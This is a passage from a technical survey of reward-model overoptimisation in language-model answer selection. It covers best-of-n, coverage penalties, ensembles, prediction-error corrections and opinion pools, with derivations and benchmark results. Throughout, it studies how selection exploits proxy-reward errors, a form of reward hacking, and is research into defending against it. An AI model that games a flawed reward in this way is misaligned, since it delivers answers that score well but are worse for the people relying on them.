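Kwa and colleagues' evidence suggests that ordinary reward models do not have heavy tails. They used an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion, to score 30,000 strings of random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 answers by a Llama chat model. The OpenAssistant scores on random text and the Starling scores on Llama's answers were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, but random text poorly represents what a language model writes.

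Sampling reveals little about extremely rare answers, so the researchers also searched for strings with very high Starling scores. The best one scored only a few points above Llama's average and was highly improbable, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average score. The strings this search found therefore did not allow a policy to reach high scores with a small KL divergence, as the theorem describes.

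Light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors have light tails, and a stronger search might find worse strings. Still, heavy tails probably don't explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes it to errors that depend on quality, where the proxy overrates features that make answers worse. The heavy-tailed theorem is more relevant to rewards from other sources, such as trading profits.

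### A loss that no rule can avoid

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest theoretical case for penalising coverage. It analyses how far each selection rule's true reward falls below that of a target policy that writes good answers. The target's coverage, C_*, is low if π_ref already writes the target's answers fairly often.

They first prove a lower bound. For any selection rule and any C_* of at least 16 that π_ref permits, there is a true reward and a proxy with root-mean-square error at most ε for which the rule falls short of a target with coverage at most C_* by at least

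¼ · √(C_* · ε²).

A simple case shows where such a loss comes from. Suppose π_ref's answers fall into 25 equally likely groups and the proxy gives every answer the same score, but answers in one group are really better by 0.5. The proxy's ε is then 0.5 × √(1/25) = 0.1, and a policy that produces only the better answers has a coverage of 25. The scores don't reveal which group is better, so any rule must pick from at least one group no more than 4% of the time. If that is the better group, the rule loses at least 0.48. The published lower bound on the loss is only 0.125 for these values, but it grows with C_* and ε in the same way.

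Caution can't prevent this loss, which occurs when the proxy gives good answers low scores. The lower bound is therefore a standard for judging other rules.

Best-of-n can fall short of that standard. For rewards between 0 and 1 and n large enough compared with C_*, Huang and colleagues prove that its shortfall is at most a constant times

C_* · log(1/ε)/n + √n · ε.

The first term is the risk that the n candidates include too few good answers, and it falls as n grows. The second term, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz limit with a coverage of n, rises. The best choice of n leaves a shortfall of about (C_* · ε²)^(1/3), ignoring constants and logarithms. With C_* = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.10, compared with 0.03 for the square root in the lower bound.

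The proof also shows that no better analysis could guarantee that best-of-n performs well in general. For large enough n, its shortfall in some cases is at least about √n · ε, even though a good target policy stays close to π_ref. In these cases, the proxy overrates answers that are rare enough to do little harm at small n but appear regularly at large n.

An exception arises when the target policy makes no answer more than C_* times as likely as π_ref does. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n then has a shortfall of about √(C_* · ε²), apart from a logarithmic factor. Questions with right and wrong answers meet this condition, because the target can produce only π_ref's correct answers, in their original proportions. If 10% of π_ref's answers are correct, each correct one becomes ten times as likely.

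### Linear weights instead of exponential ones

To meet the standard more generally, Huang and colleagues penalise coverage. (Some of them had earlier used a similar chi-squared penalty in training.) Their objective is

E_π[r̂] − (C_π − 1)/(2β).

They write β for the weight on the penalty, so their β is the reciprocal of the one here. To find the optimum, consider a small increase in π(y). It adds r̂(y) to the first term for each unit of probability and costs π(y)/(β · π_ref(y)) in the second. At the optimum, this trade-off must be equally good for every answer that π writes, which gives

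π(y) = π_ref(y) · max{0, β · (r̂(y) − λ)}.

The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight rises linearly with the score, and answers that score below λ get no weight. In the example with one overrated answer in a million, exponential weights at β = 11.6 made that answer about 100,000 times as likely, while linear weights at the same β make it less than 13 times as likely.

The algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, draws approximately from this policy without any training:

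1. Sample n answers from π_ref and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the λ for which the average of max{0, β · (r̂ − λ)} over the n answers equals 1.
3. Calculate M = β · (R_max − λ), the weight of an answer with the highest possible score, R_max.
4. Sample new answers one at a time. Accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by M, and return the first one accepted.
5. If the algorithm accepts none of n answers, return one more draw from π_ref.

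The four answers to the sea-water question scored 2.0, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.2. At β = 1, λ is 0.2 and the weights are 1.8, 1.4, 0.8 and 0. If these four stood for all of π_ref's answers, the policy would write them 45%, 35%, 20% and 0% of the time. At β = 5, λ rises to 1.4 and only the top two remain, at 75% and 25%. Softmax at β = 5 gave the top answer 88%. Even among ordinary scores, linear weights favour the top answer less strongly than softmax does, though they exclude the worst answers completely.

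Rejection sampling is practical here because the weights stay small. For scores between 0 and 1, λ is at least −1/β, so no weight exceeds β + 1. At β = 10, the algorithm needs on the order of 11 draws, up to a logarithmic factor, while rejection sampling from the tilted policy could need more than 20,000.

### Why the coverage penalty works

The guarantee for the ideal policy has a short proof. Since π maximises the objective, it does at least as well on it as the target policy, so

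E_*[r̂] − E_π[r̂] ≤ (C_* − C_π)/(2β).

To replace the proxy rewards with true rewards, add the largest possible error for each policy, √C_* · ε and √C_π · ε. The shortfall in true reward is then at most

√C_* · ε + C_*/(2β) + [√C_π · ε − C_π/(2β)].

The bracket is at most βε²/2, because the penalty grows in proportion to C_π while the possible error grows only with the square root of C_π. Setting β = √C_*/ε gives a total of at most 2√C_* · ε, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. With a KL penalty instead of the coverage penalty, the bracket would have no upper limit, since C_π can be very large while the KL divergence is small. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a KL-penalised policy can fail to achieve this guarantee at every value of β.

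They also prove that the algorithm keeps the guarantee, up to a constant factor, once n is large enough for the chosen β, and that drawing more candidates doesn't weaken it. The theorem guarantees only a minimum level of true reward, so true reward can still decline as n grows if it starts above that level.

The recommended β depends on C_* and ε, which an engineer usually doesn't know. The best n for best-of-n also depends on them, but a wrong β does not become more harmful as the computing budget grows.

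### Results on mathematics and science questions

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K, MATH, and the college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question with each language model, then repeatedly drew smaller samples from these. Four reward models scored the answers, ranging from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ArmoRM, which has 8 billion and was also used by Aminian and colleagues. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

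The table gives results on GSM8K for the smallest and largest reward models, with a budget of 8,192 candidates. The figures are changes in accuracy relative to a single answer from the same language model, so a rise from 40% to 60% correct would be +50%.

| Language model | OASST, best-of-n | OASST, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-n | ArmoRM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
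| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With OASST, best-of-8,192 was worse than a single answer for all four language models. InferenceTimePessimism avoided this loss, though for the two Phi models its gain over a single answer was too small to distinguish from zero. With ArmoRM, best-of-n had a higher average than InferenceTimePessimism for all four language models, and its lead was large for Mistral. Of the two reward models of intermediate size, InferenceTimePessimism had a small lead with the 2-billion-parameter one, and the methods were almost equal with the 3-billion-parameter one.

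The contrast was similar for Mistral on MATH. With OASST, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 20% and pessimism raised it by 10%. With ArmoRM, best-of-n raised accuracy by 102% and pessimism by 91%. For the two Phi models, however, pessimism had the higher average even with ArmoRM. The difference was four to five points, with standard errors of three to four points on each figure.

These comparisons are biased towards pessimism, because the researchers reported its best β but kept best-of-n at 8,192 candidates even where fewer would have done better. They acknowledge that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well. They attribute this to the use of right-or-wrong questions, an exceptional case in which best-of-n is already close to optimal, and expect a larger difference on tasks such as judging whole proofs. A small trial on AlpacaEval, which compares open-ended answers, was too noisy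 to show which method was better.

The practical benefit so far is that InferenceTimePessimism overoptimised less than best-of-n as n grew, over a fairly wide range of β, though avoiding overoptimisation completely usually required tuning. Part of the remaining decline in accuracy came from a shortcut in the experiments, which returned the best-of-n winner instead of a fresh draw when the algorithm accepted no answer.

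### The price of caution when scores are good

Like the cap on soft best-of-n, a coverage penalty limits how often the policy returns excellent but rare answers. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a perfect checker scores correct solutions 1 and everything else 0. Best-of-5,000 returns a correct solution 99% of the time. The coverage-penalised policy at β = 10 returns one only 1.1% of the time, however many candidates it draws. It needs a β of at least 1,000 to return only correct solutions.

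The theory allows for this, since the recommended β = √C_*/ε grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The loss comes from treating a good proxy as a bad one, which an engineer who can't measure ε may easily do. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) likewise argues that strong pessimism wastes computation when high scores are rare but informative, and its method adjusts the penalty to each prompt.

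The Mistral results with ArmoRM are consistent with this objection. On one GSM8K problem, Huang and colleagues found that ArmoRM scored at least one correct answer above every wrong one, so best-of-n would always answer that problem correctly with enough candidates. They concede that their assumptions may be too pessimistic in such cases.

### Squared error may be the wrong measure

All these guarantees use ε to measure a proxy's quality, but ε includes harmless errors as well as harmful ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and the proxy scores them all 1, while it gives wrong answers random scores between 0 and 0.5. Its ε is 0.20, but best-of-n always returns a correct answer if any candidate is correct. The proxy with the worthless top 0.1% is far worse for selection because it ruins best-of-1,024, yet its ε is only 0.03.

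Coverage is also only an indirect sign of where a proxy goes wrong. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound allows for the worst possible match between errors and probability ratios. A proof checker can be just as reliable on a proof that π_ref rarely writes as on a common one. A reward model can also be badly wrong about a common kind of answer, such as a fluent but mistaken explanation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that ε may not be the tightest measure of error, and they use it partly because it is the most common in theoretical work.

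Measuring ε is also difficult, because rare errors can dominate it. Suppose an evaluator checks 10,000 of π_ref's answers and finds no scoring errors. The evaluator can then be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.03% of answers are scored wrongly. If those errors could be as large as 1, ε could still be 0.017, and the scores of a policy with a coverage of 1,000 could overstate its true reward by more than 0.5.

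## The case for keeping the maximum and repairing the scores

Softmax selection and coverage penalties take the scores as given and limit how much influence they have. The alternative is to correct the scores and still return the top answer. This approach rests on the earlier result that no rule does better than returning the candidate with the largest posterior mean. Engineers therefore look for a correction that moves the scores towards that mean, usually of the form

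corrected score = r̂(x, y) − λ · doubt(x, y),

where λ sets the strength of the correction and doubt(x, y) estimates how unreliable the score is.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same answers. If they disagree about an answer, at least one of them is wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data. Only the random seed differed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. They then combined the five scores in three ways:

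- **Mean:** the average of the scores.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Variance-penalised:** the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose three models give answer A scores of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, and answer B scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 4.1. B has the higher mean, 1.8 against 1.5, only because of the 4.1. The worst-case rule selects A, by 1.4 to 0.5, and so does the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, by 1.50 to 0.47.

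Coste and colleagues tested the mean, worst-case and variance-penalised scores with 44-million-parameter proxies, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and up to 12,500 candidates per prompt. With clean labels, all three ended about 30% above the average single reward model. When 25% of the labels were wrong, the improvement reached about 75%. Best-of-n showed no overoptimisation with the worst-case or variance-penalised score, but with noisy labels it still overoptimised the mean.

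In reinforcement learning, the conservative scores completely prevented overoptimisation only with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more guarded conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 models with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. These models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

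Reward models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same answers. Ensembles therefore generalised better when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning, and both kinds beat single models. Neither kind eliminated overoptimisation. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. All the ensemble members made similar errors on these answers, so combining their scores didn't help.

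A short calculation shows the limit. Split each model's error into a part that all the models share, with variance s², and an independent part with variance e². The mean of k scores then has an error variance of

s² + e²/k.

In the earlier Gaussian example, where true rewards and errors both have variance 1, best-of-16 with one reward model selects answers with an average true reward of 1.25. Averaging the scores of five models with independent errors raises this to 1.61. If the models share half of the error variance, five of them raise it only to 1.40, and adding more can't raise it above 1.44. The variance penalty doesn't remove shared errors, because they cause no disagreement between the models. If every model overrates an answer by exactly 2, the variance is zero and even the lowest score is 2 too high.

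Taking a minimum is also complicated because the Bradley–Terry loss leaves the zero of the scale arbitrary, so the scores of two equally good reward models can differ by a constant on every answer to a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. Even then, they found that the minimum did worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation.

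Later work has reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches three scoring layers to one shared network. In reinforcement learning, this reached a gold score similar to that of three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to save resources, such as averaging the parameters of reward models trained under different conditions. These methods save resources by sharing a pretrained network, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that this sharing is a source of shared errors.

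### Prediction error as a measure of doubt

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate doubt with a single reward model. Their method, caution, has four steps:

1. Take the reward model's internal representation of a question and answer at an intermediate layer (the tenth, in the main experiments).
2. Train a second, lightweight network to predict this representation on answers that the language model ordinarily writes. This step needs no quality labels.
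3. For each new candidate, measure the squared distance between the predicted and actual representations.
4. Subtract a multiple of this distance from the candidate's score and return the candidate with the highest result.

The second network was trained only on typical answers, so its predictions are usually less accurate for unusual ones. Caution subtracts this prediction error from the reward score, whereas earlier reinforcement learning research on curiosity used it as a reward for exploring unfamiliar situations.

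Selection can get worse if the predictor is too good. A version with the reward model's full architecture had about half the prediction error of the simpler versions but gave slightly lower accuracy, apparently because it could also predict unusual answers. The predictor's target matters too. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's representation with the output of a random network, accuracy with 512 candidates never exceeded 75%, compared with 81% for caution.

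The paper supports the method with a linear-Gaussian model, in which each answer is a list of normally distributed features. Some features determine the true reward. The proxy weights these correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant features. The predictor trains on answers whose irrelevant features are all zero, so its error on a new answer measures how far those features are from zero.

With one irrelevant feature z, the scores are

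r̂ = r + z, and corrected score = r + z − λ|z|.

At λ = 1, the corrected score equals r when z is positive and r − 2|z| when z is negative, so it never exceeds the true reward. The winner's true reward is therefore at least as high as the highest true reward among the candidates with positive z, which make up about half of the total. If r and z both have variance 1, best-of-1,024 selection with corrected scores gives an average true reward of at least about 3.0, compared with 2.30 for raw scores and 3.25 for perfect scores.

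Yu and colleagues prove a more general version. The corrected rule's average shortfall from the best candidate stays below a fixed limit, while the best candidate's true reward grows roughly as √(2 log n), so the shortfall becomes a negligible fraction of that reward as n grows. Best-of-n on raw scores always loses the same fraction, 29% in the example.

In the theorem's model, best-of-n with raw scores also keeps improving, only more slowly, so the theorem doesn't describe overoptimisation. The theorem also assumes that the unfamiliar features never make an answer better. In the experiments, the same language model wrote both the predictor's training answers and the candidates, so the clean separation between typical and irrelevant features may not hold.

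### What caution achieved

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored them. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K but also tested it on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

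| Benchmark | Reward score only | Prediction error only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K with 512 candidates, caution was 9.6 points better than raw scores. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative and compares caution's peak with the raw scores' result at 512. Caution did not entirely remove the decline in accuracy, although the paper describes accuracy as rising steadily with n.

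On the two harder benchmarks, the best rule ignored the reward model and returned the answer with the lowest prediction error. Combining the reward score with the prediction error still helped, but on BigBench-Hard accuracy fell 7.5 points after its peak. To choose the right strength of correction, a designer would have needed to know how unreliable the reward model was on those questions.

Two examples in the paper suggest what the predictor detects. In one GSM8K problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The correct answer is the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, 100 pounds. The answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 used half of David's amount for Raymond, arrived at 50, and did not put the result in the required format. Caution moved it to 996th place. On another problem, caution moved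 a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction error filters out badly formatted answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from enforcing the format, which a simple program could also do. It is unclear how much comes from better judgements of the reasoning.

When applied to the corrected scores, softmax selection, Best-of-Poisson and a coverage penalty were about as stable as the corrected maximum alone. In this experiment, changing the selection rule added little once the scores were corrected.

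### Regularised best-of-n

A correction can also use the reference policy as evidence of quality. Jinnai and colleagues proposed two such scores in 2024, under the name regularised best-of-n. The KL version treats the choice of an answer y as a policy that always returns y. The KL divergence of that policy from π_ref is −log π_ref(y|x), so the corrected score is

r̂(x, y) + (1/β) · log π_ref(y|x).

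The Wasserstein version penalises answers that differ in meaning from the other candidates. The Wasserstein distance is the least cost of turning one distribution into another, where the cost is the probability moved times the distance it moves. If all the probability starts on y, spreading it evenly over the candidates costs their average distance from y. The score is therefore

r̂(x, y) − (1/β) · (1/n) · Σ_j distance(y, y_j).

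A separate model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the distance between two texts is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists. Suppose three of four candidates are close paraphrases, 0.1 apart, and the fourth is 0.8 from each of them. The average distances are 0.25 for each paraphrase and 0.6 for the outlier. With 1/β = 2, the outlier wins only if its reward score is more than 0.7 points above that of the best-scoring paraphrase.

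Both rules are deterministic. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) added stochastic versions, which optimise over all probability distributions on the candidates. The stochastic KL rule draws each candidate with probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(β r̂). The stochastic Wasserstein rule starts with equal probability on every candidate, then moves each candidate's share to the candidate with the highest score after subtracting a penalty for the move.

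The stochastic versions are guaranteed to be optimal in the worst case, against an opponent who may lower the rewards within certain limits. For the Wasserstein rule, the errors on two answers can't differ by more than the distance between the answers, so similar answers must have similar errors. Ichihara and colleagues did not check whether real reward models' errors stay within these limits, and the guarantees don't directly cover the deterministic versions.

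The comparison used three sets of prompts, 128 answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and five proxy reward models. Each penalty weight was set on separate prompts. A gold reward model was then used to compare each rule's choice with that of best-of-n. A win rate of 50% means the rule did as well as best-of-n.

| Rule | Lowest and highest win rate | Settings above 50%, out of 15 |
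|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, deterministic | 49.0%, 62.2% | 10 |
| Wasserstein, stochastic | 49.5%, 51.2% | 5 |
| KL, deterministic | 13.9%, 50.0% | 0 |
| KL, stochastic | 1.4%, 42.3% | 0 |
| Random pick | 0.8%, 52.7% | 1 |

The deterministic Wasserstein rule did best where the proxy was nearly useless. On harmlessness prompts, where the proxy's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the gold scores, the rule reached 62.2%, while best-of-n did worse than a random pick. The rule made no difference with the most accurate proxy.

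The KL rules failed partly because language models give shorter texts higher probabilities, so the penalty favours short answers whether or not they are good. In all 15 settings, the deterministic rule did best with the smallest KL weight tested. A weight of zero would reproduce best-of-n, so there is no sign that the KL term helped.

The stochastic KL rule did worse than a random pick in 10 of the 15 settings. Its formula counts π_ref twice, because the candidates already come from π_ref. But the double counting doesn't fully explain the result, since a penalty weight near zero should make the rule almost identical to best-of-n. Tuning selected the largest available weight in 11 settings. The poor results may reflect the implementation as well as the rule, and they are weak evidence against randomising in general.

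Ichihara and colleagues also tried a much simpler correction, which favours longer answers by subtracting a penalty inversely proportional to length. It beat best-of-n in 12 settings, by up to 4.8 points. A direct correction can match a far more elaborate one when the bias is this simple.

### A weighted pool of models

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine any number of language models and reward models into one score. Each model i gives an answer a score s_i, which is its log-probability for a language model and r̂ for a reward model. The target distribution is proportional to

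exp(Σ ω_i s_i).

With π_ref and one reward model, this is π_ref^ω₁ · exp(ω₂ r̂), which becomes the tilted policy if ω₁ = 1 and ω₂ = β. Statisticians call such a combination a logarithmic opinion pool and usually require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. Wang and colleagues drop both requirements, which gives the "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool" of the title.

The candidates are sampled from π_ref, so answers that π_ref makes more likely are already favoured. The selection score therefore weights log π_ref by ω₁ − 1, which avoids the double counting in the stochastic KL rule. The system can then sample from a softmax over these scores or return the highest-scoring answer.

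To set the weights, the researchers take 200 questions with known answers, generate candidates and mark each one right or wrong. They start with every weight at 1 and use gradient steps to increase the average gold reward of a softmax draw. The softmax is useful here because its probabilities change smoothly with the weights, whereas a hard choice usually stays the same after a small adjustment and so provides no gradient. Once the weights are fixed, the system no longer needs the softmax.

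The best weight on a reward model's score can be negative if the model is reliably wrong. Wang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice science questions, pairing a vision-language model with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they controlled. Once that accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the best weight was negative because a high score was then evidence against an answer.

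A model that is right more often than not can also receive a negative weight if it shares errors with a better one. Suppose the margins by which two models score a correct answer above a wrong one are normally distributed, with means of 1 and 0.2, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The better model alone picks the correct answer 84% of the time, but adding the two scores reduces this to 75%.

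The paper shows that the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where μ contains the average leads and Σ is their covariance matrix. Here they are 0.88 and −0.40, and accuracy rises to 87%. The weaker model's score mostly reflects the shared error, so subtracting part of it from the better model's score removes some of that error. A hard choice reaches this accuracy as long as the weights have the right proportions, while a softmax draw only approaches it as the weights grow without limit.

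The main experiment pooled four small language models on GSM8K, without a separate reward model. Each model's score was its average log-probability per token. The researchers let each model in turn write up to 200 candidates per question and tested the calibrated weights on 1,119 new questions. The table gives accuracy averaged over n from 20 to 200.

| Model writing the candidates | One answer | Best plain best-of-n | Pool, softmax | Pool, top answer |
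|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Returning the top answer beat the softmax draw in all four cases, though the lead was small for Phi-3.5. The plain best-of-n column is biased upward because it shows the best of several scoring methods, chosen after seeing the results. The pool still beat it by one to three points when a weaker model wrote the candidates.

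Phi-3.5 received the largest weight every time. Much of the gain over a single answer therefore probably came from a stronger model judging a weaker model's work. When Qwen2 wrote the candidates, Gemma and Qwen2 itself received negative weights.

Weighting the pool by the formula Σ⁻¹μ was less dependable than direct calibration. On Gemma's candidates, it did no better than a single answer, apparently because the estimated covariance matrix was nearly impossible to invert accurately.

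### Errors that a repair cannot detect

The main objection to all these methods is that each corrects only the errors its own signal can detect. An ensemble misses errors that its members share, and caution misses errors in familiar kinds of answer. The Wasserstein score can make selection worse if most candidates share a mistake, because it then penalises the few that avoid it. A calibrated pool depends on its labelled examples, and its few weights can't correct an error that none of its models' scores reveal.

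After a repair, selection favours whatever errors remain. Suppose the proxy ranks answers perfectly except that it puts a worthless 0.1% at the top, and a repair correctly demotes nine-tenths of them. The chance that best-of-1,024 returns a worthless answer falls from 64% to 10%, but with 10,240 candidates it is back at 64%. The repair is valuable because it allows ten times as many candidates at the same risk, but a large enough n still makes a worthless answer likely.

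Yu and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They agree that nobody could list every way of fooling a reward model, so they propose learning what typical answers look like instead. Caution can then flag kinds of bad answer it hasn't seen before. They also argue that a coverage penalty treats all unusual answers alike, whereas correcting each score can spare an unusual answer that the reward model is likely to judge well. This reply doesn't cover mistakes that look ordinary.

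Softer selection doesn't fix those mistakes either. Suppose 30% of π_ref's answers contain a fluent mistake and score 1, while the correct answers score 0.5. Best-of-16 almost always returns a mistake. The tilted policy with β = 3 returns one 66% of the time, still more than twice the rate of a single draw from π_ref. Every positive β keeps the rate above 30%, so making correct answers more likely than under π_ref requires changing the scores.

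Softer selection limits how much more likely any answer can become, which gives it an advantage over repair when errors are rare and nobody has detected them. An engineer can use both, as Coste and colleagues did when they combined conservative ensemble scores with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues also describe KL penalties and better reward models as complementary, because the penalty doesn't correct errors in the scores and a policy should move away from π_ref where the improvement is reliable.

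## Whether smoothing does more than optimising less

Smoothing can look better than it is when softmax selection and best-of-n get the same number of candidates. With the proxy whose top 0.1% of answers are worthless, a softmax over 1,024 candidates at β = 20 has an average true reward of 0.93, while best-of-1,024 averages 0.36. But best-of-20 also averages 0.93, with about a fiftieth of the candidates. Lowering β and lowering n both keep the policy closer to π_ref, so a comparison at equal n may only show that best-of-n was optimising too hard.

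Two other comparisons are fairer. One gives both rules the same KL divergence from π_ref, which makes sense if moving away from π_ref does harm of its own, such as loss of abilities. The other tunes each rule to maximise its true reward, which makes sense if only the true reward matters.

### A proxy that fails above the 90th percentile

Suppose an answer's true reward equals its proxy percentile u up to 0.9 and is zero above that. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

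∫₀^0.9 u · n·u^(n−1) du = n/(n + 1) · 0.9^(n+1).

The tilted policy with percentiles as scores has density β·e^(βu)/(e^β − 1), so its expected true reward is

[(0.9 − 1/β) · e^(0.9β) + 1/β] / (e^β − 1).

| Rule | KL divergence | Average percentile | Chance of a worthless answer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 0 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 0.405 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 19.0% | 0.486 |
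| Best-of-3 | 0.43 | 75.0% | 27.1% | 0.492 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 90.9% | 65.1% | 0.285 |
| Best-of-50 | 2.93 | 98.0% | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| Tilted, β = 2.65 | 0.25 | 69.9% | 25.0% | 0.460 |
| Tilted, β = 3.73 | 0.43 | 75.6% | 31.9% | 0.452 |

Best-of-n peaks at n = 3 and the tilted policy at about β = 2.65. Best-of-n does better in both fair comparisons, by 0.03 when each is at its best setting and by 0.04 when both have a KL divergence of 0.43. Softmax selection would look better if both rules chose from 50 candidates, because it earns about 0.46 at β = 2.65, while best-of-50 earns almost nothing.

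The two policies with a KL divergence of 0.43 have nearly the same average percentile, but best-of-3 is more likely than the tilted policy to return answers between the 31st and 84th percentiles. The tilted policy is more likely to return answers from the bottom and the very top of the ranking, and in this example the top answers are worthless.

Both rules are far from the best possible result. A policy tilted by the true reward instead of the proxy would earn 0.66 at the same KL divergence. If an engineer knew where the proxy failed and discarded every candidate above the 90th percentile from a set of 50, the best remaining candidate would earn 0.88. Repairing the scores this way gains far more than any choice between these two rules.

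### Errors that favour tilting

With a different pattern of errors, tilting gives a higher true reward than best-of-n at equal KL divergence. Suppose the worthless answers lie between the 60th and 80th percentiles, and true reward equals the percentile everywhere else. At a KL divergence of 0.43, the average true reward is 0.57 for the tilted policy and 0.54 for best-of-3, because best-of-3 returns more of the worthless answers.

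Tilting also gives a higher average true reward than best-of-n at the same KL divergence in the earlier Gaussian example, where true reward and noise both have variance 1. If the tilt uses the raw scores, its KL divergence is β² and its average true reward is β, so a KL divergence of K gives an average true reward of √K. That is 1.35 at the KL divergence of best-of-16, compared with 1.25 for best-of-16, and 1.78 at the KL divergence of best-of-64, compared with 1.66 for best-of-64.

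The tilted policy needs more candidates to achieve this. Its coverage at the first of these settings is about 40, and the number of candidates a softmax needs to approximate a tilted policy grows in proportion to coverage. Even with 40 candidates, the softmax is only a rough approximation, whereas best-of-40 has an average true reward of 1.53. In this comparison, smoothing therefore does better when KL divergence is limited, but the hard maximum does better when the number of candidates is limited.

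### Best-of-n is close to optimal for the proxy

Several theoretical results show that best-of-n gets close to the highest possible proxy reward for its KL divergence. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that any policy that nearly matches the tilted policy's proxy reward, without a larger KL divergence, must be close to the tilted policy itself. If its average proxy reward is at most ε lower, then

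KL(π‖π_β) ≤ β · ε.

This follows from the equation that identified the tilted policy as the optimum of KL-regularised reward maximisation. Write the equation once for π and once for π_β, then subtract. If the two have the same KL divergence from π_ref, the result is

KL(π‖π_β) = β · (E_{π_β}[r̂] − E_π[r̂]).

In the example above, the average percentiles of best-of-3 and the tilted policy differ by 0.0065, so the divergence between the two policies is 3.73 × 0.0065, or about 0.024.

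A similar result holds for the win rate, the probability that a policy's answer beats a fresh draw from π_ref. Beirami and colleagues show that the win rate depends on the scores only through their percentiles. Without ties, it equals the average percentile, which is n/(n + 1) for best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues credit *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* with showing that this is nearly the highest win rate possible at the same KL divergence. Best-of-3 wins 75.0% of the time, compared with an optimum of 75.6%, and best-of-16 falls short of its optimum by only about 0.01 percentage points.

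These results assume that the reward used for selection also determines the win rate. If people judged the answers, the win rate would depend on percentiles of the true reward, and best-of-n on the proxy could be far from optimal. In the example where the top tenth is worthless, the tilted policy has a higher proxy win rate but a lower true reward.

The KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy limits how much their expected true rewards can differ. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two policies give to any set of answers differ by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between them. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected true rewards differ by at most the same amount. The limit is 0.11 for best-of-3 and its tilted counterpart, and the actual difference is 0.04. For best-of-16 and the tilted policy with the same KL divergence, the limit is only 0.03.

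With percentile scores, softmax selection from a very large pool at β = 17 is nearly equivalent to best-of-16, whatever errors the proxy makes. Smoothing therefore works almost entirely by optimising less in this case.

### When the two rules coincide

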